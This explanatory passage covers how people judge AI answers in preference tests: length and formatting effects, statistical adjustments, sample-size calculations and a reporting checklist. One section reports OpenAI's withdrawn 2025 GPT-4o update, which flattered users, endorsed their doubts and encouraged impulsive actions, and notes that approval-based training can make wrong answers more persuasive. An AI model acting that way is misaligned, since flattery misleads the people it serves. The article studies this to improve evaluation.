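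Length had a similar effect of 8% in the full analysis. Varied vocabulary, measured in a way that barely depends on length, had the largest positive effect, 17%. This effect may reflect better writing or the use of specific terms that the question calls for.

Bold text raised an answer's odds of being preferred by 16% when people voted after one question, but by only 3% when they had continued the conversation. Perhaps bold text makes a strong first impression that fades as people read more. But people chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or read more carefully from the start.

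### What forum voters choose

Jahan and colleagues' LFQA-HP-1M is much larger, with 1.3 million preferences between answers to about 300,000 long-form questions. Over 95% of them must come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, because the other two sources contain only about 53,000 comparisons. The dataset is therefore mainly evidence about forum voters rather than raters in A/B tests.

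The researchers took a varied sample of 5,074 pairs, scored each answer on nine qualities with automatic tools, and calculated how well differences in the scores predicted people's choices. The resulting formula predicted 68% of choices in pairs that weren't used to create it. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41) and conciseness (0.17). Factuality had a weight of only 0.05.

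People may care about the truth even if factuality gets a small weight. The tool may measure it badly, most answers may score alike, or voters may be unable to tell which answer is correct. Factuality was the most important quality in Kamoda and colleagues' study, where workers rated it themselves. Relevance had a negative weight in LFQA-HP-1M (−0.31), but readers are unlikely to want irrelevant answers. The relevance scores probably overlapped with those for coherence and completeness, which makes the separate weights hard to interpret.

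In Jahan and colleagues' tests of LLM judges, GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with the human choice. This suggests that GPT-4o favours length more than the human voters do, but it doesn't measure how much the voters favour length.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Researchers often try to remove the effect of length statistically. They usually start with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength, *s*, and assumes that the log-odds of A beating B equal the difference between their strengths:

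$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = s_A - s_B$$

If the strengths are equal, the log-odds are 0 and each system wins half the time. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the stronger system wins 73% of the time. Finding the strengths that best fit all the votes makes it possible to rank many systems, even if some pairs were never compared directly. The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so *SciArena* (2025), a comparison of answers to scientific questions, counts each tie as half a win for each system.

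To adjust for length, researchers add a term to the model:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = s_A - s_B + \gamma d$$

Here *d* is the difference in length between the two answers and γ is its estimated effect on the votes. When the answers are equally long, *d* is 0 and only the strengths matter. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a similar method for an LLM judge. It estimates which system the judge would prefer if both wrote equally long answers.

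In a simple example, *d* is 1 if A's answer is longer and −1 if B's is longer. Suppose 1,000 decided votes come out as follows.

| | Votes | Won by A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 560 (70%) | 0.85 |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 80 (40%) | −0.41 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 640 (64%) | 0.58 |

The first row gives *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + γ = 0.85, and the second gives *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> − γ = −0.41. Adding the equations and halving gives a difference in strength of 0.22, while subtracting and halving gives γ = 0.63. A would therefore win about 55% of the time if the answers were equally long. Its lead over 50% shrinks from 14 points to about 5, because most of it came from A having the longer answer so often.

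The calculation needs some pairs in which B's answer is longer. If A's answer were always longer, we could estimate only the sum of the two effects from the votes. Votes on other systems can help estimate γ, but only if length affects those votes in the same way.

### Adjustments to real rankings

The best-known adjustment for length and style comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two unlabelled chatbots. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that the organisers divide the difference in length by the total length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. They treat headings, lists and bold text the same way.

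In the 2024 votes, length had by far the largest effect. When two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one that was longer by one standard deviation won about 56% of the time. After the full adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In an even clearer case from Huang and colleagues, NVIDIA's own chatbot beat one trained by GPT-6 Astra 39 times and lost 18 times in a special round of 65 comparisons. But when the researchers used all the votes from that stage of the study and adjusted for length and formatting, the two chatbots' ratings were almost level, at 1,061 and 1,054.

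The estimates for individual features are less stable. Bold text had a clear effect in Huang and colleagues' first stage and none in the second, while length had a clear effect only in the second. In the Chatbot Arena data, bold text had almost no effect once the analysis included length. Since these features usually occur together, a modest change in the systems or the voters can shift the estimated effect from one feature to another.

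### Bias or completeness

A statistical adjustment for length can't show why people prefer longer answers. If they are impressed by length itself, the adjustment removes a bias. But a longer answer may be better because it explains a step that the shorter one omits, and then the adjustment removes some of the credit it deserves.

An example from Huang and colleagues suggests that people can have good reasons to prefer longer answers. After receiving the votes on its first chatbot, an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained a new version that raised the median answer length from 61 tokens to 508. Even after adjustment for length and formatting, the gap between the agent's chatbot and NVIDIA's shrank from 207 rating points to 35. The longer answers probably had more of what people wanted, though the adjustment may be inaccurate for such an extreme change.

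Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjusted rankings agreed more closely with benchmarks that don't use people's preferences. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but it lowered the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, from 0.72 to 0.64. This is evidence against assuming that adjustment reveals a model's true quality. It doesn't prove that the original ranking was better, because these benchmarks don't measure how well a model explains things.

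Yang and colleagues examined the problem experimentally for JudgmentBench. In their legal comparisons, where overall choices recovered the intended order better than rubrics did, the higher-level answer was also longer 99.3% of the time. A statistical adjustment could therefore barely separate the effect of length from that of level.

The researchers brought back 12 lawyers for 300 new comparisons, matched to pairs the lawyers had already judged. The researchers kept the "excellent" answer and had the model rewrite the lower-level one to reverse the difference in length. For example, if the original had been 400 words shorter than the excellent answer, the new version was about 400 words longer. The lawyers chose the excellent answer in 43.7% of the new comparisons, down from 70.3%.

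To estimate the effect of length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter later hurt it. Let *L* be that effect and *Q* the effect of everything else, both in percentage points:

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length was associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers (95% confidence interval: about 44% to 94%).

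The result does not establish that 66% of the lawyers' preference was bias, because the model had to add hundreds of words and may have used them for useful analysis. In that case, some of the rewritten answers were better than the "excellent" ones, and the lawyers were right to choose them. The original comparisons also give little sign that lawyers simply preferred longer answers. They chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length, and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

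### Experiments that separate the two

Researchers can separate the effects of length and completeness by editing an answer to change only one of the two. For the question about Oreos and bread, they could start with an answer that explains both foods correctly and make three new versions of it.

| Change to the answer | Length | Useful content | What a preference would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat points and add empty phrases | Longer | Same | Choosing the padded version suggests a length bias |
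| Add how the starch in bread stiffens | Longer | More | Choosing the fuller version could reflect either cause |
| Replace the explanation of the bread with padding | Same | Less | Choosing the original shows that raters notice completeness |

The padded version is useful only together with the fuller one. If raters prefer the fuller version 70% of the time and an equally long padded version 60% of the time, length alone could explain about half of the fuller version's lead over 50%. Subject experts should check that the padding adds nothing and that the new content is correct.

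Formatting is easier to isolate, because researchers can show the same words with and without headings and bold text. A preference for the formatted version may still be reasonable if that version is easier to use. Researchers can test ease of use by timing how long readers take to find a particular fact in each version.

Testing the effect of confident tone also requires edited pairs of answers. Researchers can write both well-established and doubtful claims with and without words such as "probably". It is sensible for raters to prefer the confident wording only for established claims, but if they also prefer it for doubtful ones, an overconfident system would gain votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an adjustment for sentiment, but this doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because it classifies answers from very negative to very positive, and a negative answer can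 be as confident as a positive one.

### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

People can prefer a flattering answer even when it harms them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

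OpenAI had tested the update with a small number of users before release. This test, which OpenAI calls an A/B test, measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how people used the model, as well as choices between two answers. The results suggested that users liked the update, and OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company put more weight on the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

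The users' reactions may have accurately reflected what they liked at the time, but they were a poor guide to whether the model's advice was good for them. OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for flattery.

Training may have been part of the cause. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. More generally, researchers have found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

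Researchers can test whether flattery affects preference by using questions that include a mistaken belief. For example, someone might write that blood thinners dissolve clots and ask how quickly they work. One answer accepts the mistake and praises the question, while the other politely corrects it. The raters should include some people who hold the belief, because a hired rater has no stake in being right and may find the praise easier to resist.

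## Designing, sizing and reporting a comparison

Suppose a science museum uses system A to answer questions on its website, and the staff plan an A/B test to help decide whether to switch to system B. Most problems that could spoil the result are much easier to prevent before the first vote than to correct afterwards.

### The claim and the questions

The staff first write down the claim they want to test, which is that people who send questions to the museum would, on the whole, prefer B's answers to A's. They also decide that switching to B would be worthwhile only if its true win share were at least 55%. They need a figure like this to work out how many votes to collect.

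The museum staff draw the questions at random from those that arrived in the past month, because the claim is about the museum's own visitors. Using recent questions also lowers the risk that a system was trained on the same question. Krishna and colleagues checked 300 of the ELI5 questions they had used to test their system and found that 81% had at least one paraphrase in the training data. If two visitors asked the same question in different words, the staff keep only one version, since the other would add little information.

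*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that prompts that bring out differences in quality produce wider margins, so researchers need fewer judgments, while open-ended prompts narrow the margins. But a 60% win share on questions hand-picked to show a difference might be only 52% on the questions visitors actually ask, so the museum keeps its random sample and accepts that it will need more votes. A developer looking for any sign that a new version is better could reasonably choose questions on which A and B are likely to differ.

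Each system answers each question once, with the settings the museum would use. Raters then see what visitors would get.

### Finding and checking raters

The raters are members of the public who choose topics that interest them, as the museum's visitors do. The museum's scientists separately check the facts in a random sample of answers.

Screening raters properly can take a lot of effort. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) began with 200 Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates of at least 99%. The workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities of a good summary, explained the task in their own words, and judged three summaries. The researchers compared these judgments with their own. The last document also included an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which 62 workers failed to follow. Only 26 did well enough to advance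 to a second stage, which took about an hour of rating, and 12 finished it. Both stages together cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 who qualified.

Eight of the 12 workers then completed a new task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for workers who hadn't gone through the screening. But on a sample of 50 questions, their scores correlated at only 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% interval, −0.61 to 0.65, is too wide to show whether the workers were right. One worker who passed the screening usually submitted scores before there was time to read the article. Pay for the first stage worked out at $2 an hour, which is unlikely to attract careful people.

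The museum screens its raters with control pairs, each containing a good answer and a copy to which a scientist has added one fault that an attentive reader could find, such as a step that contradicts an earlier one. Candidates judge ten pairs in an online session, supervised so that they can't hand the task to a chatbot, and must get at least eight right. Someone who guesses has a 5% chance of passing, and someone who notices 90% of the faults has a 93% chance. With only two pairs, a guesser would have a 25% chance of getting both right.

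In the main test, each rater judges 20 real pairs with three more control pairs hidden among them to catch anyone who loses interest after qualifying. The staff exclude raters who get two or more of the three wrong. This rule would remove half of the raters who guess and about 3% of those who notice 90% of the faults. The staff write the rule down before they see any votes, so that nobody can try several rules and keep the one that favours B. Votes on control pairs don't count toward the win share.

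### Running the test

The remaining choices are simpler.

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Ask which answer is better overall | This is the preference that the claim is about. |
| Put the two answers in random order | A habit of choosing the first answer then favours neither system. |
| Remove system names and use the website's typeface and layout for both answers | Raters should judge what visitors would see, including any headings and lists the systems write. |
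| Let raters open the answers' sources and use a search engine | They can then check a doubtful claim instead of guessing. |
| Allow ties, leave them out of the win share and report how many there were | Forcing a choice would turn some ties into random votes. |
| Allow about four minutes per pair | Two 200-word answers take nearly two minutes to read, which leaves some time for checking. |
| Pay by the hour, including for the screening | Payment per pair would reward haste. |

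If the claim were about content alone, the staff would also have to remove differences in headings and lists. They would need to check that this didn't make one system's answers harder to read, as may have happened to Elicit in Hwang and colleagues' comparison.

### Relevant and random documents

One of Krishna and colleagues' comparisons shows what can go wrong when a test is too small. To test whether the Wikipedia passages their system retrieved made any difference, they replaced the passages with random ones and asked the volunteers to compare the two sets of answers. The table also includes one of the comparisons with human references.

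| Comparison | Votes for first | Votes for second | Ties | First's win share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant v. random documents, 60% setting | 78 | 64 | 51 | 55% (47–63%) |
| Relevant v. random documents, 90% setting | 52 | 63 | 54 | 45% (36–54%) |
| Human reference v. system, 60% setting | 138 | 29 | 36 | 83% (77–88%) |

The intervals come from the usual formula, applied to the decided votes. For the first row it gives

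$$0.55 \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{142}} = 0.55 \pm 0.08.$$

If researchers repeated a test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true win share.

Krishna and colleagues concluded that random documents had almost no effect on the quality of the answers. The first row doesn't show this, because it is consistent with a true win share of 50% but also with 60%, which would be a substantial advantage for relevant documents. In the third row, by contrast, even the bottom of the interval is far above 50%.

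The second row helps the researchers' case. Together, the two settings give 130 votes to 127, a win share of 51% (interval 44% to 57%). If the documents had the same effect in both settings, this interval rules out a 60% preference but not a 55% one. The researchers would have needed about 860 decided votes to have an 80% chance of showing that the two kinds of answer were practically equal (a true win share between 45% and 55%), assuming the true share is exactly 50%.

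Another measurement better supports their broader claim that the system made little use of the passages it retrieved. Answers the model wrote from relevant passages shared 52.3% of their words with those passages. When it wrote from random passages instead, without seeing the relevant ones, its answers still shared 51.2% of their words with the relevant passages.

In the 60% setting, relevant documents also won on factual correctness, by 10 to 2, with 9 ties. Taken alone, this result would be significant at the 5% level, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference. But the volunteers made three kinds of judgment in each of two settings, which makes six tests. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of getting at least one such result by luck. In the 90% setting, random documents won on correctness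 by 29 to 23. Krishna and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the smaller samples. The museum's staff can avoid this problem by choosing the overall preference as their main result in advance.

All these intervals assume independent votes, which is doubtful when only 20 people cast them. If the volunteers shared the 142 decided votes equally, each cast about seven. A volunteer who likes concise answers would tend to favour them in all seven, so those votes contain less information than seven votes from different people.

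### How many votes to collect

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one of two systems. A test with 100 people has more than 80% power to detect this preference, while one with 25 people has about 30%.

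In the small test of 25 people, a result has to be at least 18 to 7, or 72%, to be significant at the 5% level. Every significant result in favour of the better system would therefore overstate the true 65%. If researchers publish only their significant results, many published differences will be larger than the true ones.

The museum can use three steps to calculate how many votes it needs, where *n* is the number of decided votes. It can start by assuming a true win share of 60%.

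1. If the systems were equally good, the sampling error of the win share would be 0.5/√*n*. A significant result has to be 1.96 times this far from 50%, which is 0.980/√*n*.
2. With a true share of 60%, the sampling error is √(0.6 × 0.4)/√*n*, or 0.490/√*n*. In 80% of tests, the observed share will be higher than 60% minus 0.84 times this error, which is 60% minus 0.412/√*n*.
3. The test has 80% power if these two distances just fill the gap between 50% and 60%:

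$$\frac{0.980 + 0.412}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.10, \qquad n = \left(\frac{1.392}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 194.$$

For a true share of 55%, the gap is half as wide, so the museum needs about four times as many votes.

| True win share | Decided votes for 80% power | Total votes if 20% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 59 |
| 65% | 85 | 106 |
| 60% | 194 | 243 |
| 55% | 782 | 978 |
| 52% | 4,903 | 6,129 |

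Many studies are too small to detect modest differences. According to a survey that Gehrmann and colleagues cite, the median human evaluation covers 100 generated texts, and only 23% of papers on text generation report a statistical analysis. One hundred independent, decided votes give 80% power only if the true win share is about 64% or more.

A win share should be reported with the rate of ties, which affects both the number of usable votes and how much the result matters in practice. If 80% of comparisons are ties, a 55% win share for B means that B wins 11 comparisons in 100 and A wins 9. The preference may be real, but most visitors wouldn't notice the change.

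The staff also have to decide when to stop collecting votes. If they test for significance after each fifth of the votes and stop at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a winner between two equally good systems rises from 5% to about 14%. They should either analyse the votes once, after collecting the planned number, or use a method designed for repeated checks.

### More questions or more raters

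The figures in the table assume one vote per question. If several people judge the same pair, their votes tend to agree because they have read the same two answers. Let *m* be the number of votes per question and *r* the correlation between two of those votes. The museum then has to multiply the total number of votes by

$$1 + (m - 1)r.$$

This factor comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *m* independent votes on a question would divide the variance by *m*. When votes are correlated, each shares some of its error with the other *m* − 1, so averaging reduces the variance by less.

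With three votes per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.6, so detecting a 55% win share takes about 1,250 votes instead of 782. A correlation of 0.3 isn't high. Two raters with that correlation agree on 65% of pairs if the votes divide equally between the systems overall.

| Votes per question | Questions needed | Total votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 782 | 782 |
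| 3 | 417 | 1,251 |
| 5 | 344 | 1,720 |
| 10 | 289 | 2,893 |

The museum needs at least about 235 questions (782 × 0.3), however many people judge each one. Extra raters can show which answer people prefer for the questions in the test, but not whether other questions would give the same result. They are even less useful when agreement is high. If the correlation between votes on the same question were 0.6, using three votes per question would multiply the total number of votes needed by 2.2.

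Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, found the same pattern with real votes. For each of 500 pairs of machine-written sentences, ten Mechanical Turk workers judged which sentence sounded more natural. The researchers then drew these votes at random until they could name the better system with a nominal certainty of 99.9%. In one version of the harder comparison, they needed an average of 281 votes with one worker per pair, 668 when the majority of five workers decided each pair, and 954 with seven.

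Part of that difference comes from majority voting, which loses information by treating a 4 to 3 decision the same as a 7 to 0 decision. The researchers also checked for a winner after every pair, so the true certainty may be lower than 99.9%. Their sentences had at most 20 words, and results could differ for long answers, but the argument for using more questions doesn't depend on length.

Card and colleagues recommend using more workers as well as more items. They simulated studies in which people rate texts on a scale, and found that a common design, with three workers and 100 items, usually had too little power unless the difference was large. Raters on a scale differ in how generous they are, and using more raters averages this out. In an A/B test, a rater's generosity applies to both answers, but raters still differ in taste, which is a reason to use more of them. The museum can do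 this without repeating questions by giving different questions to different raters.

The same formula applies when one rater casts several votes, with *m* as the number of votes per person. Suppose the correlation between a person's votes is 0.05, which would mean that raters' true win shares for B typically differ from the average by about 11 percentage points. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers cast seven decided votes each, so the factor is 1.3, and the interval for relevant against random documents widens slightly, to 46–64%. The preference for human references over the system would still hold if the correlation were far higher.

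Ignoring how each rater behaves across items can make results look more certain than they are. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that *p*-values rose when the analysis accounted for this behaviour. On one dataset, the best number of raters went from 40 to 100.

### The museum's numbers

Each of the museum's raters judges 20 real pairs. If 20% are ties, each person casts 16 decided votes, and a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the number of votes needed by 1 + 15 × 0.05, or 1.75. To detect a 55% win share, the museum needs 782 × 1.75 = 1,369 decided votes, or about 1,711 votes including ties. That requires 1,711 different questions and 86 raters. The museum also asks a second rater to judge 100 of the pairs, and uses those votes only to measure agreement.

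At four minutes per pair, the main votes take 114 hours. If half of the candidates pass, screening 172 people takes another 115 hours. The hidden control pairs and second ratings add 24 hours. At $20 an hour, the test costs about $5,000. If the staff cared only about a win share of 60% or more, the test would cost about $1,400.

The correlation and the tie rate are guesses, so the staff should run a small pilot and repeat the calculation with less favourable values. They shouldn't use the pilot's win share as the difference to detect, because it could easily reach 65% by luck in a small pilot.

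Simulation can handle designs too complicated for these formulas. Following Card and colleagues' method, the staff would assume a true win share and realistic differences between raters and between questions, generate thousands of simulated sets of votes, and analyse each set as they plan to analyse the real one. The power is the share of these analyses that give a significant result in the right direction.

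*A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used simulation to plan a listening test of 24 systems. Since the aim was to rank the systems, the researchers defined power as the chance of recovering the right ranking. They found they needed at least 80 participants for 90% power, and recruited 106, who made 3,180 judgments.

### Rankings that depend on two votes

A ranking can be fragile even with a very large number of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top system in a Bradley-Terry ranking. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

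The two votes were unusual because in each, the second-placed model had lost to a far weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such a loss is very unlikely, so it lowers the loser's estimated strength much more than a loss to a close rival would.

Removing the two most damaging votes is a deliberately harsh test. Losing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. Rankings based on confidence intervals are meant to allow for near ties, but Huang, Shen and colleagues found cases in which a model lost its sole first place in those rankings too after a few votes were removed.

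MT-bench, a smaller collection with 80 prepared questions and expert raters, was far more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The researchers suggest that the careful questions and expert raters were responsible. Another possible explanation is a wider gap between the top two models, since MT-bench included only six models and the leader's closest rival came from a different company.

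Getting a ranking roughly right can take far fewer raters than establishing the gaps between neighbouring systems. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, found that about 100 raters were enough to rank seven systems in nearly the same order as the full data did, but it advises caution about small differences between neighbours.

With only two systems, the check is a simple count of how many of the winner's votes would have to be removed to reverse the result. Removing 15 of the 78 votes for relevant documents would put random documents ahead, while putting the system ahead of the human references would require removing 110 of the references' 138 votes. This count complements a confidence interval but can't replace it, because it doesn't account for questions and raters outside the sample.

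### What papers leave out

Readers can make few of these checks if a paper doesn't describe its test. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers that used people to evaluate long generated text, all from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. It looked for 20 details that would help others interpret or repeat the evaluation. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20. The table shows ten of these details.

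| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure careful rating | 22% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| Filtering of the collected data | 6% |
| Power analysis to set the sample size | 0% |

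Some researchers may have taken these steps without mentioning them. But Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however vague, so fewer papers than they counted must have adequate descriptions. Not every detail applies to every study, but they expected most papers to report 15 or 16, and only five reported more than 13.

Among papers that gave the sample size, the median was 170 items. An A/B test with 170 independent votes and no ties would have 80% power only if the true win share were about 61% or more. However, only 22% of the papers used pairwise comparisons, and the power calculation is different for ratings on a scale.

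Mei and colleagues argue that a short paragraph can hold most of the essential details, and offer one about their own study as a model. But that paragraph gives their raters' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, while their methods section gives 81%.

The museum could report its main result in two sentences: "Raters preferred B in 767 of 1,369 decided comparisons (56%; 95% interval 52.5% to 59.5%, allowing for several votes per rater). Another 342 comparisons were ties." This would be good evidence that visitors prefer B. It wouldn't show that B's true win share is at least 55%, the level the staff had set as worthwhile, because the interval extends below 55%.

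### Reporting checklist

- **Claim:** the readers and kind of question it covers, the main outcome, and the smallest difference that matters.
- **Questions:** where they came from, how the researchers chose them, and how they dealt with duplicates and possible overlap with training data.
- **Answers:** the version and settings of each system, the number of attempts per question, and the average length. For human references, who wrote them and under what conditions.
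- **Raters:** how many took part, how the researchers recruited and screened them, what they knew about the subject, and how much they earned per hour.
- **Task:** the exact instructions, the order and format of the answers, and whether raters saw sources or a reference.
- **Quality checks:** results on control pairs, the time raters took, and how many raters or votes the researchers excluded and by what rule.
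- **Sample size:** the calculation behind it, the number of votes per question and per rater, and the rule for stopping.
- **Results:** wins, losses and ties as counts, then the win share with an interval that allows for repeated questions and raters.
- **Agreement:** the measure, the number of pairs behind it, and the treatment of ties.
- **Changes:** anything the researchers decided after seeing the votes.
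- **Data:** the questions, answers and individual votes, with anonymous rater numbers so that others can repeat the analysis.
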